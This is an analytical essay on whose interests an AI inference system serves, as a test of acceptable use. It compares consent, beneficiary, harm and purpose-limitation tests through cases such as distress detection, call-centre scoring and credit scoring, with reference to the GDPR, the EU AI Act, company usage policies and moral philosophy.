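# Whose Interests a System Serves as a Test of Acceptable AI Use

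## One capability, different uses: the question and its terms

Acceptable-use rules limit what people may do with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislatures write some of them, and companies that sell AI write others for their customers. Many of these rules concern systems that draw conclusions about people from their faces, voices, messages or movements. The same software can often help the person whose data it reads or work against them. One possible test would therefore permit a system to read someone's data when it serves that person's interests, and restrict it when it serves someone else at that person's expense. Laws and companies already apply competing tests, based on the person's consent, the damage a use may do, or why the data was first collected.

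### Three uses of distress detection

Software can detect distress in a person's voice or writing, with varying success. Depression measurably alters speech and language. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on the recordings researchers use to build such software, lists changes in prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), word choice, sentence complexity and the structure of what a person says. Some systems, such as the model in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026), use only the acoustic properties of speech, not the words. That model's severity scores translate into the scales of two standard clinical questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety.

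Some of these systems work better than others. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on the psychological effects of AI, describes one system whose readings of loneliness, depression and anxiety correlated highly with people's self-reports. It also describes a commercial test that measured stress from speech and had poor reliability and validity.

Suppose one such system works well and three parties use it. A woman asks the assistant on her phone to listen to her evening voice notes and tell her when she has sounded low for several days. An employer runs the system on its call centre recordings and scores each employee partly on how they sounded. A social media platform runs it on users' posts, and when a post suggests that someone is thinking of suicide, the system flags it for a human reviewer.

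The employer's use is already widespread. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3 per cent of survey respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording. The recording usually comes with sentiment analysis, software that rates the emotional tone of speech or text. According to union representatives, the resulting scores can change variable pay by up to 40 per cent. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and feared penalties for their tone or accent. Employers also score calls on things other than tone. The British company Co-op Legal Services grades its staff's calls against more than 50 criteria with a tool that runs on OpenAI's technology, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026).

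Four terms describe the parties to these uses. The **data subject** is the identifiable person the data is about, whether or not they use the system. The **user** is the person who gives the AI system its instructions. The **deployer** is the organisation that builds the system into a product or process and decides what the system is for. A **bystander** is a data subject who is neither user nor deployer and usually does not know that anyone is processing their data.

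In the mood diary, the same woman is the user and the data subject, and the company behind the assistant is the deployer. In the call centre, a manager is the user, the employer is the deployer, and the call handler and the customer are both data subjects, since their voices are on the same recording. The customer is also a bystander, at least if nobody has mentioned the scoring. The call handler fits that term less well, since she knows the software is running but may not know what it measures. On the platform, the person who wrote the post has an account, but the platform's staff give the AI system its instructions, so the writer is probably a bystander too. The writer is not always the person at risk. A post from someone who is afraid for a brother is partly about the brother, who may never have joined the platform.

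Legal texts use some of these words a little differently. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a deployer more widely, as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). An earlier version of the Act called this party the "user" (Yesiltuna, 2026), so in older commentary the "user" of a call-scoring tool may well be the employer. The Act also states that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer, in an explanatory paragraph reproduced on ai-act-law.eu (*Recital 13 Deployer*).

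A **capability** is what a system is able to do, such as detect distress or match a face to a name. A **use** is a capability that someone applies to someone's data for a purpose. The mood diary, the scored calls and the flagged post share a capability but differ in who gives the instructions, whose data goes in and what happens to the result. They all involve **inference**, which here means using data a person disclosed to derive a fact about them that they did not disclose. The call handler, for example, let the customer and her employer hear her voice but did not tell either of them that she was depressed.

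### Four tests

Laws and company rules sort uses like these by four tests, often in combination.

Under the **consent test**, a use is acceptable if the data subject has validly agreed to it. Agreement counts as consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Under the **beneficiary test**, a use is acceptable if it serves the data subject's interests and suspect if it works against them. A use can therefore be acceptable without the person's consent, or suspect despite it. Applying the test requires some account of the person's interests, which may differ from what the person asks for.

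Under the **harm test**, a use is acceptable unless it causes, or risks, enough unjustified damage. The data subject does not have to gain anything, and damage to other people counts too. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a small chance of a suicide can be at least as great a risk as a near-certain annoyance.

**Purpose limitation** is the rule that an organisation may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting it. This test starts from why the organisation collected the data, while the other tests start from the new use.

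For distress detection, the four tests raise different questions:

| Test | Mood diary | Scored calls | Flagged post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did she understand what the assistant would infer, and who else might see it? | Could the call handler refuse without risking her job? | Does accepting the platform's terms amount to agreeing to this screening? |
| Beneficiary | Does the tracking help her, or mainly keep her in the app? | Do the scores help the call handler, or only her employer? | Does the flag bring help to the person at risk, or mainly protect the platform? |
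| Harm | What happens if a reading is wrong, or leaks? | How much can a bad score cost her, and what justifies that cost? | How does the damage from a false alarm compare with that from a missed warning? |
| Purpose limitation | Do the voice notes also feed advertising? | If the employer recorded calls to settle disputes, may it now score emotion? | Is screening compatible with the purpose for which the platform holds the post? |

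The answer in one row does not determine the answers in the others. A call handler might freely agree to scoring that lowers her pay, and a platform's screening might bring help to someone who would have refused to be screened if asked.

### Where the rules stand, and who enforces them

A data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The GDPR has applied across the EU since 2018. Its opening articles, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, give the central role to the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Each member state sets up an independent public authority to enforce the law and handle complaints from people whose data is processed.

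All three uses seem to count as "profiling" under the GDPR, which uses the term to cover automated evaluation of a person's health, behaviour or performance at work. But the regulation exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity, so the woman with the mood diary can track herself as she likes. The company that runs her assistant cannot claim the exemption for its own processing.

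The AI Act regulates AI systems more as products, and how strict its rules are depends largely on the risk a system poses in its intended use. It bans a few practices, including most emotion recognition at work, and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It has been in force since August 2024 but takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, moved the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act binds both deployers and "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. National market surveillance authorities do much of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, in most cases, also the systems that a company builds on its own model.

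Under the Act's definitions, different rules could apply to cases that look alike to the people involved, such as two employers scoring the same call for the same purpose. The European Commission's text defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that analyses the sound of a call handler's voice fits that description, but software that reads only the transcript or the words of a post does not appear to.

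A **usage policy** is a company's contract rules on what customers may do with its AI. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including businesses that build on Claude and the people who use what those businesses build. For individual customers, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the contract. Anthropic enforces the policy with sanctions ranging from a warning to loss of access. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their current form since 20 November 2026, customers who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal.

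The call handler is not a party to her employer's contract with its AI supplier. If the employer breaks the supplier's usage policy, she can report it, but the supplier decides whether to act. She also has her own right under the GDPR to complain to a public authority.

A **model specification** is a company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the model's behavior and leaves people's conduct to the usage policies. The Model Spec is also partly a target that current models do not fully meet. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns of a gap between intention and reality. A model specification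 places no duties on customers. The company implements it through training and testing, and no regulator enforces the document as such.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Principals include "operators" (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Third parties are people whose interests Claude should give weight to, though it does not act on their behalf. Operators correspond roughly to deployers, and bystanders would normally be third parties. If an employer had Claude score its calls (leaving aside whether the usage policy would allow that), the call handler would also be a third party. Claude would have reason to consider her interests, but not to follow her instructions.

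### Why a rule may attach to the use

A legislature that objected to call scoring could ban building any system that can detect distress. Such a rule would be short and fairly easy to check. It would also rule out the mood diary and the screening tools that, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, may find people at risk earlier and improve their treatment. It might make ordinary conversation with an assistant worse too, since a system that cannot tell when someone is upset will struggle to answer them tactfully. Many data subjects want these things, and a rule about uses can allow them while still restricting the employer's call scoring.

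Current rules mostly take this approach. Anthropic says its policy focuses on how people use its products and bars no industry outright. The European Union explicitly did the same in its amending law of July 2026, which bans AI systems from the market if they make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law's recitals add that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. Virtual try-on and medical simulation can use that ability, and both remain lawful if the person in the image explicitly consents.

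The amendment also places duties on the makers of AI. A provider may not market a system intended for such images, or a general image generator from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making them. A ban on a use can therefore oblige a company to limit what its product will do. The case for not banning a capability also depends on how many people want its other uses. That case is strong for distress detection and for image generation in general, but very weak for a system whose only function is to produce sexual images of children. The amendment keeps such systems off the market, with narrow exceptions such as criminal investigation.

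Rules about uses are harder to check than rules about capabilities. An inspector can play recordings to a system to learn whether it detects distress. But the inspector needs facts from outside the system to learn whether the recordings in a real case come from a diary or a headset, and what the recipient of the scores will do with them. The AI Act deals with part of this difficulty in advance by tying many duties to a system's "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It also takes account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a company sold a mood diary for private use and employers began to run it on their staff's calls, that would be such misuse, provided the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

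## What "for" and "against" a person can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about a use of AI and still disagree about whether it passes the beneficiary test, because they mean different things by serving someone's interests. They may be thinking of what the deployer is trying to do, what will probably happen to the person, what the person would want after some thought, or whom the system acts for.

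### Four readings

On the **aim** reading, a use is for a person if the deployer is trying to benefit her. Suppose a university, worried about suicides, runs distress detection software on its students' emails and sends a campus officer to the door of anyone the software flags. Most of the flags are false, and students stop telling their friends by email how they feel. On this reading the use is still for the students, because the university is trying to help them. But it will probably leave them worse off, most of them would reject it if they understood it, and the software follows the university's instructions. It is also common for a use to benefit people the deployer isn't trying to help. For example, a bank may block suspicious payments only to cut its own losses, but its customers still benefit.

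The **effect** reading looks at the expected effect on the person's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. An insurer that wants to pay out less analyses the voices of customers who ring it, looking for early signs of a treatable disease, and writes to those who seem to have it. One customer watched her father die of the disease and decided long ago that she would rather not know. If early treatment works well enough, the letter will probably still improve her life. The insurer is acting for its own sake, its system does not work for her, and she does not want the letter, so only the effect reading makes this a use for her. (Whether anyone may help her against her will is the problem of paternalism.)

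On the **preference** reading, whether a use is for or against a person depends on what that person wants, provided they have thought about it and know the relevant facts. Imagine historians who run face recognition on a secret police archive to identify informers. One former informer, now retired, hopes they will identify him because he thinks his neighbours deserve to know. He will probably lose friends and peace of mind. The historians care more about the archive than about him, and their software does not act on his behalf. But he has thought it over and still wants to be identified, so on this reading the use is for him.

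Finally, on the **role** reading, a use may be for a person because the system acts as her agent, pursuing her interests when they conflict with other people's. For example, a hospital's software reads incoming brain scans and moves likely strokes up the queue. The hospital wants each patient to recover, a patient with a stroke will probably gain, and she would agree to it if asked. But the software is not her agent, and it will move her down again when someone sicker arrives. Claude's constitution draws a similar distinction between principals and third parties. A system can be a person's agent and still serve her badly, as when a budgeting assistant loses its user's money.

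Aim is probably the weakest of the four as a basis for a rule, since a deployer can sincerely want to help and still do harm. Effect and preference look more promising, but both depend on some account of what a person's interests are.

### Interests and well-being

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, holds that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, meaning she gains or loses depending on how it turns out. He distinguishes "ulterior interests", which are long-range goals such as raising a family or writing a book, from "welfare interests" in things like health and enough money, which people need whatever their goals are. A person has a welfare interest in her health even if she does not care about it. Her ulterior interests depend on what she wants, but a strong wish is not enough to create one. For example, a football fan who has placed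 no bet may long for a win without having a stake in it.

This helps anyone who builds a system for strangers, because the builder can assume that a caller has a stake in her health without knowing what she wants from life. The retired informer's case is harder to classify. If he has campaigned for years to open the archive, he has an ulterior interest in what the historians do, but if the idea came to him yesterday, he may have only a wish.

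Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984) describes harm as a setback to interests, which for legal purposes must also be a wrong. Cohen's *Harm* (2018) defends a version of this account and tests it on a theft. Harold secretly takes five dollars from Bill to stop him from buying a drink that would make him extremely sick. Harold means well and Bill ends up better off, but Cohen still counts the theft as a small harm because Harold wrongfully set back Bill's interest in controlling his own money. If people have a similar interest in controlling who reads their messages, someone who secretly read Bill's messages to protect his health would harm him in the same way.

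Feinberg thought that a person's interests could be added up into one overall interest, so that gains in one part of her life could cancel losses in another. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, rejects this. If Perry is right, the insurer's letter may be for the customer's health and against her peace of mind, with no further fact about whether it is for her overall.

Perry also thinks that one person can harm another without fault or a violation of rights, and that fault matters to blame and legal liability instead. Suppose a lender correctly works out that a man is a poor risk and charges him more. This could be a harm by Perry's standard, but by Feinberg's and Cohen's it is one only if the lender wronged him. The word "against" in the beneficiary test seems closer to Perry's sense. If it covered only wrongful setbacks, nobody could apply the test without first deciding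 which uses were wrong, which is what the test is supposed to help people decide.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, an assistant that kept bad news from its user could be serving her, as long as she never found out and didn't suffer from not knowing. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person any experiences she valued without her knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

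Desire theorists say that people do well when they get what they want, but they must specify which wants count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire improved a life, taking up the drug would be a good idea. An app that makes its user crave notifications and then supplies them is similar. A desire theorist can reply that what people want for their lives as a whole matters more. But a young man who has known only a monastery may choose to stay for life because he cannot imagine anything else, so some theorists count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed.

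That brings the effect reading very close to the preference reading. If the retired informer understands what exposure will cost him and still wants it, an informed-desire theorist may have to say that it is good for him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the person must actually have the desire. A system that works out what its user would want if she knew more, and gives it to her, is not satisfying any desire she has.

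On an "objective list" theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. One reply is a hybrid view on which these things benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. One can also consistently believe that knowledge would be good for the insurer's customer and that nobody may force it on her, since a theory of well-being does not by itself imply anything about what others may do.

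Nobody can settle this dispute before writing a usage policy, and for many uses they may not need to. Health and enough money matter on all three views, at least as means to other things. The theories give different answers about uses like a companion app that cheers someone up while her friendships lapse.

### Treating someone merely as a means

People who have lost nothing by a use of their data sometimes still object that someone has used them. Immanuel Kant's "Formula of Humanity" tells people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Using people is usually fine, as when a customer uses a waiter to get dinner. The difficulty is defining "merely", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* reviews a long series of attempts.

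One proposal is that I treat you merely as a means if you cannot consent, meaning that you have no chance to stop me by refusing. Deception, coercion and secrecy all take that chance away. For example, a customer cannot refuse to have software score her voice if she does not know it is happening. But a collapsed jogger cannot refuse resuscitation either, and the passer-by who provides it does nothing wrong.

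Another proposal is to test whether the person could share the user's goal. She cannot if pursuing it would defeat goals of her own that she is unwilling to give up. For example, a call handler who needs her full pay cannot share her employer's goal of paying her less whenever she sounds flat. The test seems right about this case, but it does not distinguish her situation from fair competition, since two finalists in a fair tournament cannot share each other's goals either.

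Requiring actual consent faces different counterexamples. A doctor who tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save him acts without consent, as does someone who stands where a stranger's body keeps the sun out of her eyes. Consent also may not be enough. If a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools on the condition that she become his personal slave, many people would say that he is just using her, even if she understands and accepts the offer.

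Parfit took "merely" more literally and applied it to people who regard someone as a mere tool. His example is a gangster who sees a barista that way and would treat her however suited him. He buys a coffee, pays for it and leaves. He has a bad attitude but does not seem to have acted wrongly. The example also counts against the aim reading, because an employer may care nothing for its staff and still treat them properly.

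No definition so far fits every case, and some philosophers treat the ban as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. The ban explains why secrecy and pressure can be objectionable even when they leave the person no worse off. It helps much less with ordinary bargaining, where each side wants something the other would rather not give.

### Against, compared with what?

To call a use "against" someone is to say that it leaves her worse off than some baseline, and Cohen calls the choice of that baseline the baseline problem. Suppose Sue is drowning, and a man in a boat could reach her but turns away. He has not made her worse off than she was when he arrived, but he has left her much worse off than people normally are, on dry land. Cohen uses the first comparison and concludes that the man acts wrongly but does not harm her. There is no agreed solution to the problem. Johansson and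 Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, call various well-known attempts to fix the baseline "seriously problematic".

An AI system's effect on a person can be measured against three obvious baselines: what would happen if nobody processed her data, what happens under the present practice, and what others owe her. These roughly match three tests that Perry draws from Feinberg's work, which compare a person's position with what it would have been if the agent had not acted, with what it was before, and with what it would have been if the agent had acted properly. One of Feinberg's cases shows why the third test is needed. A negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. The patient is better off than he was before or would have been without treatment, but worse off than he would have been with the treatment the doctor owed him.

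Suppose a lender that charges all its borrowers the same price introduces a scoring model for 1,000 applicants. The model saves 800 of them €80 each and costs the other 200 an extra €200 each. Compared with the present practice, the model is for the 800 and against the 200.

Suppose next that a lender with no access to applicants' data could not screen out people who will not repay, and would have to charge everyone €250 more than the present flat price. Even the applicants who pay most under the model are then €50 better off than they would be with no processing. Suppose, lastly, that the lender owes each applicant a price based on correct records but has mixed up some files, so that 20 of the 200 pay extra when they should have saved €80.

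| Compared with | Applicant who saves | Applicant correctly charged more | Applicant charged more by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | €330 better off | €50 better off | €50 better off |
| Present flat price | €80 better off | €200 worse off | €200 worse off |
| Price from correct records | No difference | No difference | €280 worse off |

A deployer that may choose its own baseline can therefore get almost any verdict it likes. A baseline of "no processing" makes most uses look good, because few modern services would work well without data. Present practice is easier to establish, but it includes whatever is already unfair. It also changes over time, so after ten years the model will be the present practice, and withdrawing it would count as against the 800.

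Deployers can also make the "no processing" comparison by asking what would have happened without them in particular. Feinberg imagined a gang that abducts a model the day before a beauty contest she would have won. A second gang was about to do the same, so she would have missed the contest even without the first. Feinberg still thought it obvious that the first gang harmed her. For the same reason, a company that sells call-scoring software has a weak defense if it argues that a competitor would have sold the same thing.

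The last baseline is what others owe the person. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that acts or omissions can harm a person by leaving him "worse off after them than he should then be". This baseline counts the 20 applicants with the wrong files as harmed, though the "no processing" comparison counts them as winners. But it only helps if there is some agreement about what the lender owes. Someone who believes the lender owes all borrowers an equal price will compare the model with the flat price and object on behalf of all 200. It seems best to use this baseline where a law, a contract or a professional standard settles what is owed, and otherwise to start from the present practice and say so.

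### Before and after the score

Even with the flat price as the agreed baseline, whether the lender's model is for or against an applicant can depend on whether it is judged before or after the scores come in. An applicant who knows only the overall proportions has an 80 per cent chance of saving €80 and a 20 per cent chance of losing €200, so her expected gain is 0.8 × €80 − 0.2 × €200 = €24. The model is therefore for every applicant in that position before the scores come in, but afterwards it is against the 200 who lose money.

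The €24 figure gives a euro lost the same weight as a euro gained. Shiffrin (2012) observes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that preventing harms seems to matter more morally than providing comparable and often greater benefits. If a loss counts more than 1.6 times as much as an equal gain, the average applicant no longer benefits.

Philosophers have argued about which moment such a test should use, in connection with T.M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an action is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and a large group cannot add its small objections together. Nobody may reasonably reject a principle because of a burden on themselves if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

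If people object *ex post*, once they know how things turned out, the lender's model fails. Each of the 200 can complain of losing €200, while each of the 800 could complain only of paying €80 more under the flat price. The size of the groups makes no difference, so the model would fail even if it saved 999 people €80 each and cost one person €200. If people object *ex ante*, on the basis of their prospects, everyone expects to gain €24 and nobody has a complaint.

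Each view has troubling consequences in other cases. Suppose a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. If you leave it, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as your pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer faces a 1 per cent chance of that injury, which is equivalent to a tenth of your pneumonia, so you may leave the mine in place. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau objects that someone is certain to step on the mine, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury. Ex ante reasoning also seems to allow a rule that picks a few people at random for painful medical experiments without their consent, since almost everyone can expect to gain from it.

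The ex post view handles risk badly. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Most people would choose the second, but the ex post contractualist seems to have to choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. By the same reasoning, driving would be impermissible, because it is sure to kill some blameless pedestrian eventually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Scanlon favoured ex post justification in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

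Nobody can know which children the vaccine will fail, but the lender's applicants already have records, and the model only reads them. The €24 is the expected gain for an applicant who knows nothing about her own record. One who has missed several payments might put her chance of paying more at 70 per cent, and she should expect to lose €116. Applicants can expect to gain only if their chance of paying more is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent. Many will have some idea whether they are above or below that figure, and those who expect to lose can object before anyone scores them. The Encyclopedia's Amish farmer, who lives under a flight path and gets nothing from air travel but the risk of falling debris, can also object in advance.

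Adopting a policy also differs from applying it to a particular person. Frances Kamm asks whether a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people say yes. She then asks whether the city may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road when braking would mean that the five patients in the ambulance die, and many people say no. The stakes in lending are far lower, but a similar division makes sense. When the lender decides whether to adopt the model, it should look at applicants' prospects, separately for any group whose members can identify themselves in advance. Once the model has scored a particular woman, her outcome is no longer a 20 per cent chance, and the lender should be able to justify the extra €200 to her. Suikkanen's own proposal also combines prospects and outcomes. People object on the basis of what actually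 happened to them, but the risks they had to live under count as well.

The lender could avoid much of the conflict by charging each of the 800 savers €50 more, which would raise the €40,000 needed to refund the other 200. The savers would still be €30 better off than under the flat price, and nobody would be worse off at either moment. A lender might refuse because a rival could then offer the savers the full €80. That is a real commercial reason, but the lender would have to give it to the 200 people who pay more as a result.

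### Uses that are neither for nor against the person

A system can use people's data without acting on their behalf or for anyone against them. For example, a statistics office might use phone records to count how many people commute between two towns, or a hospital's researchers might compare ten thousand old scans to see how a disease develops. Nobody is trying to help or hurt any particular person in the data. Most of the people will be unaffected, and they may have no view about how their data is used.

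The beneficiary test, as defined so far, doesn't determine whether these uses are acceptable. If it permitted only uses that serve the data subject, it would rule out most statistics and much medical research. It would be more sensible to restrict only uses against the data subject, which would allow this work but leave open whether the office and the hospital should have asked the data subjects.

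Kantians might object that these people are still being used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using someone's cells or information counts as using the person, and notes that if it does, the ban on treating people merely as means applies to biobanks and technology companies. The commuter count seems closest to the case of the stranger who unknowingly provides shade. Each involves taking something the person will not miss, and a rule against either would be hard to take seriously.

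Donated tissue is different, because the donor chose what it was for. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein has tried to explain the moral danger of taking specimens given for medical research and using them for other purposes, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *How to Treat Persons*. Feinberg's account of interests suggests one explanation. Advancing a cause can be an ulterior interest, so a woman who gave tissue to cancer research after her sister died of cancer may have a real stake in that research. If so, the study is partly for her, even if it never affects her health. Selling the tissue to a cosmetics company would set back her interest, even if she never heard about the sale. Another donor, who signed the form without much thought, may have no stake in the research or the sale.

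A neutral use can also stop being neutral. Researchers who train a depression detector on a thousand recordings do nothing for or against the speakers. If an employer then buys the detector and runs it on its staff's calls, it may be used against an employee who was one of those speakers, and against a colleague who never gave anyone a recording.

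## Consent: the person's permission

A researcher who wants to use a woman's voice in a study of depression can ask whether she minds. Under the consent test, her answer decides, or nearly decides, whether the use is acceptable. The GDPR contains a detailed version of this test. It lists consent first among six legal grounds for processing personal data, and an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it.

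### What counts as consent under the GDPR

Under Article 4(11) of the European Union's GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds a right to withdraw consent, and Article 9 requires consent to be explicit where the data is sensitive. If the company behind the mood diary relied on consent, it would have to meet all of these conditions.

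The woman's consent is freely given only if she has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without detriment. A company usually fails this condition if it requires data that its service does not need. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), written by a joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, give the example of a photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location for advertising. Editing a photo does not require the user's location, so her consent is not free. (The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board or EDPB, reissued the guidelines in 2020 with small changes.) Similarly, the mood diary's company could not make mood tracking conditional on the woman's agreement to advertisements based on her mood.

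Consent is specific if the person agrees to particular purposes, and to each one separately if there are several. A single "I agree" that covered mood tracking, advertising and the training of new models would not be specific. However, people may consent to whole areas of research, because scientists often cannot predict exactly what they will study.

A person's consent is informed only if she knows at least who is processing her data and for what purposes. The company has to ask in plain language and keep the request apart from its other terms. Her consent is unambiguous if she does something to give it, such as ticking a box. Silence does not count, and neither does a box the company ticked for her.

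She can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. If she turned the tracking on with one tap, the company cannot make her write a letter to turn it off. Her withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, though.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of several kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, although national law can keep the ban in place even when a person consents. A depression score seems to be health data, since the regulation's definition covers mental health. The regulation does not define "explicit", but explicit consent must involve more than the clear affirmative action that all consent requires.

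Even consent that meets every condition does not make a use lawful by itself. The Working Party points out that consent cannot justify collecting data that the stated purpose does not require, or processing that is fundamentally unfair.

### When the other party has more power

Under recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is not a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. The recital mentions public authorities in particular, and the Working Party applies the same reasoning to employers. A call handler who depends on her employer for her income can hardly refuse monitoring without worrying about the consequences, even if her manager sincerely tells her she is free to refuse.

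The Working Party therefore accepts an employee's consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew plans to film in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

The rule does not protect the call handler much by itself. An employer that cannot rely on her consent can look for another legal ground, and the others do not require her agreement. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* that employers usually justify recording work calls by a legal obligation or by their own legitimate interests. They must tell their staff, and they will often need to check that the monitoring is proportionate. The AI Act's ban on most emotion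 recognition at work may help her more, because it applies whether or not she agrees.

Whether refusing costs anything also depends on the baseline price. *Murky Consent* (2024), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, describes an online shop that offers customers a 10 per cent discount if they let it track what they do on its website. The shop can call this a reward for agreeing, while a customer who values her privacy can call it a surcharge for refusing. The Working Party treats substantial extra costs as a sign that consent is not freely given. That probably rules out very large discounts but not small ones, though someone still has to decide which price is normal.

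### The case for asking

The retired informer wants the historians to identify him, though he will probably lose friends over it. The insurer's customer does not want a letter that would probably improve her health. The consent test lets them decide, so nobody else has to work out what is good for each of them, which would take a theory of well-being and a lot of information about their lives.

*The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Solove, who describes this approach as an attempt to be "neutral about substance". Solove means this as a criticism, but neutrality has advantages. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company or state that acted on its own theory would impose it on everyone who held a different one. The person also usually knows things that nobody else does, such as how she would cope with bad news.

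Consent can also change what kind of act someone performs. The philosopher Heidi Hurd, whom Solove quotes, calls this "moral magic" because consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. If two women receive the same mood score but only one asked for it, the score could be a service to her and an intrusion on the other.

Solove is one of the best-known critics of consent in privacy law, but he does not want to abolish it. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services. Most of the choices people make are badly informed, so if the law overrode all of those choices, people would have very little freedom left. He thinks respect for autonomy requires letting people make some bad decisions.

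### Too much to read and too much to decide

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) criticises laws that give people rights over their data and then leave them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits themselves. He calls this "privacy self-management" and argues that people cannot do it well.

Much of the evidence in *Murky Consent* is about reading privacy notices. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor found in 2008 that the average notice had 2,514 words, and that reading them would take a person about 201 hours a year. Ten years later, the notices of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. Simpler notices do not seem to help. Omri Ben-Shahar and his team gave people notices of varying simplicity and found essentially no effect on how much they understood or were willing to disclose. In a Pew survey, 52 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a company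 with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

Short notices also leave out the details that matter. A person may know who will process her data and for what purpose, but not how likely the processing is to harm her. To find out, she would need to know how good the company's security is, who else receives the data and what the company's algorithms can infer from it. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

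Even a person who understood every consent request would get too many of them. Thousands of organisations process data about her, and the GDPR requires separate consent for separate purposes. The EDPB acknowledges that people who face several requests a day stop reading them. The harms also add up across decisions. She may tell one shop her shoe size, another her postcode and a third her birthday, each for a good reason, and regret it when someone combines the three. Solove therefore thinks that people should assess the harms and benefits of disclosure cumulatively, which separate requests do not let them do.

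These objections are most convincing for requests that interrupt people who are trying to do something else, as cookie banners do. They are weaker for the mood diary, because the woman went looking for an app whose purpose is to track her mood, and she has to decide only once. She may fail to foresee what else the company could infer from her voice, but she is not clicking "accept" just to dismiss a banner. Even people who do click without reading may still care about privacy, despite some commentators' claims that they do not, since people also put off decisions about things they care about a great deal.

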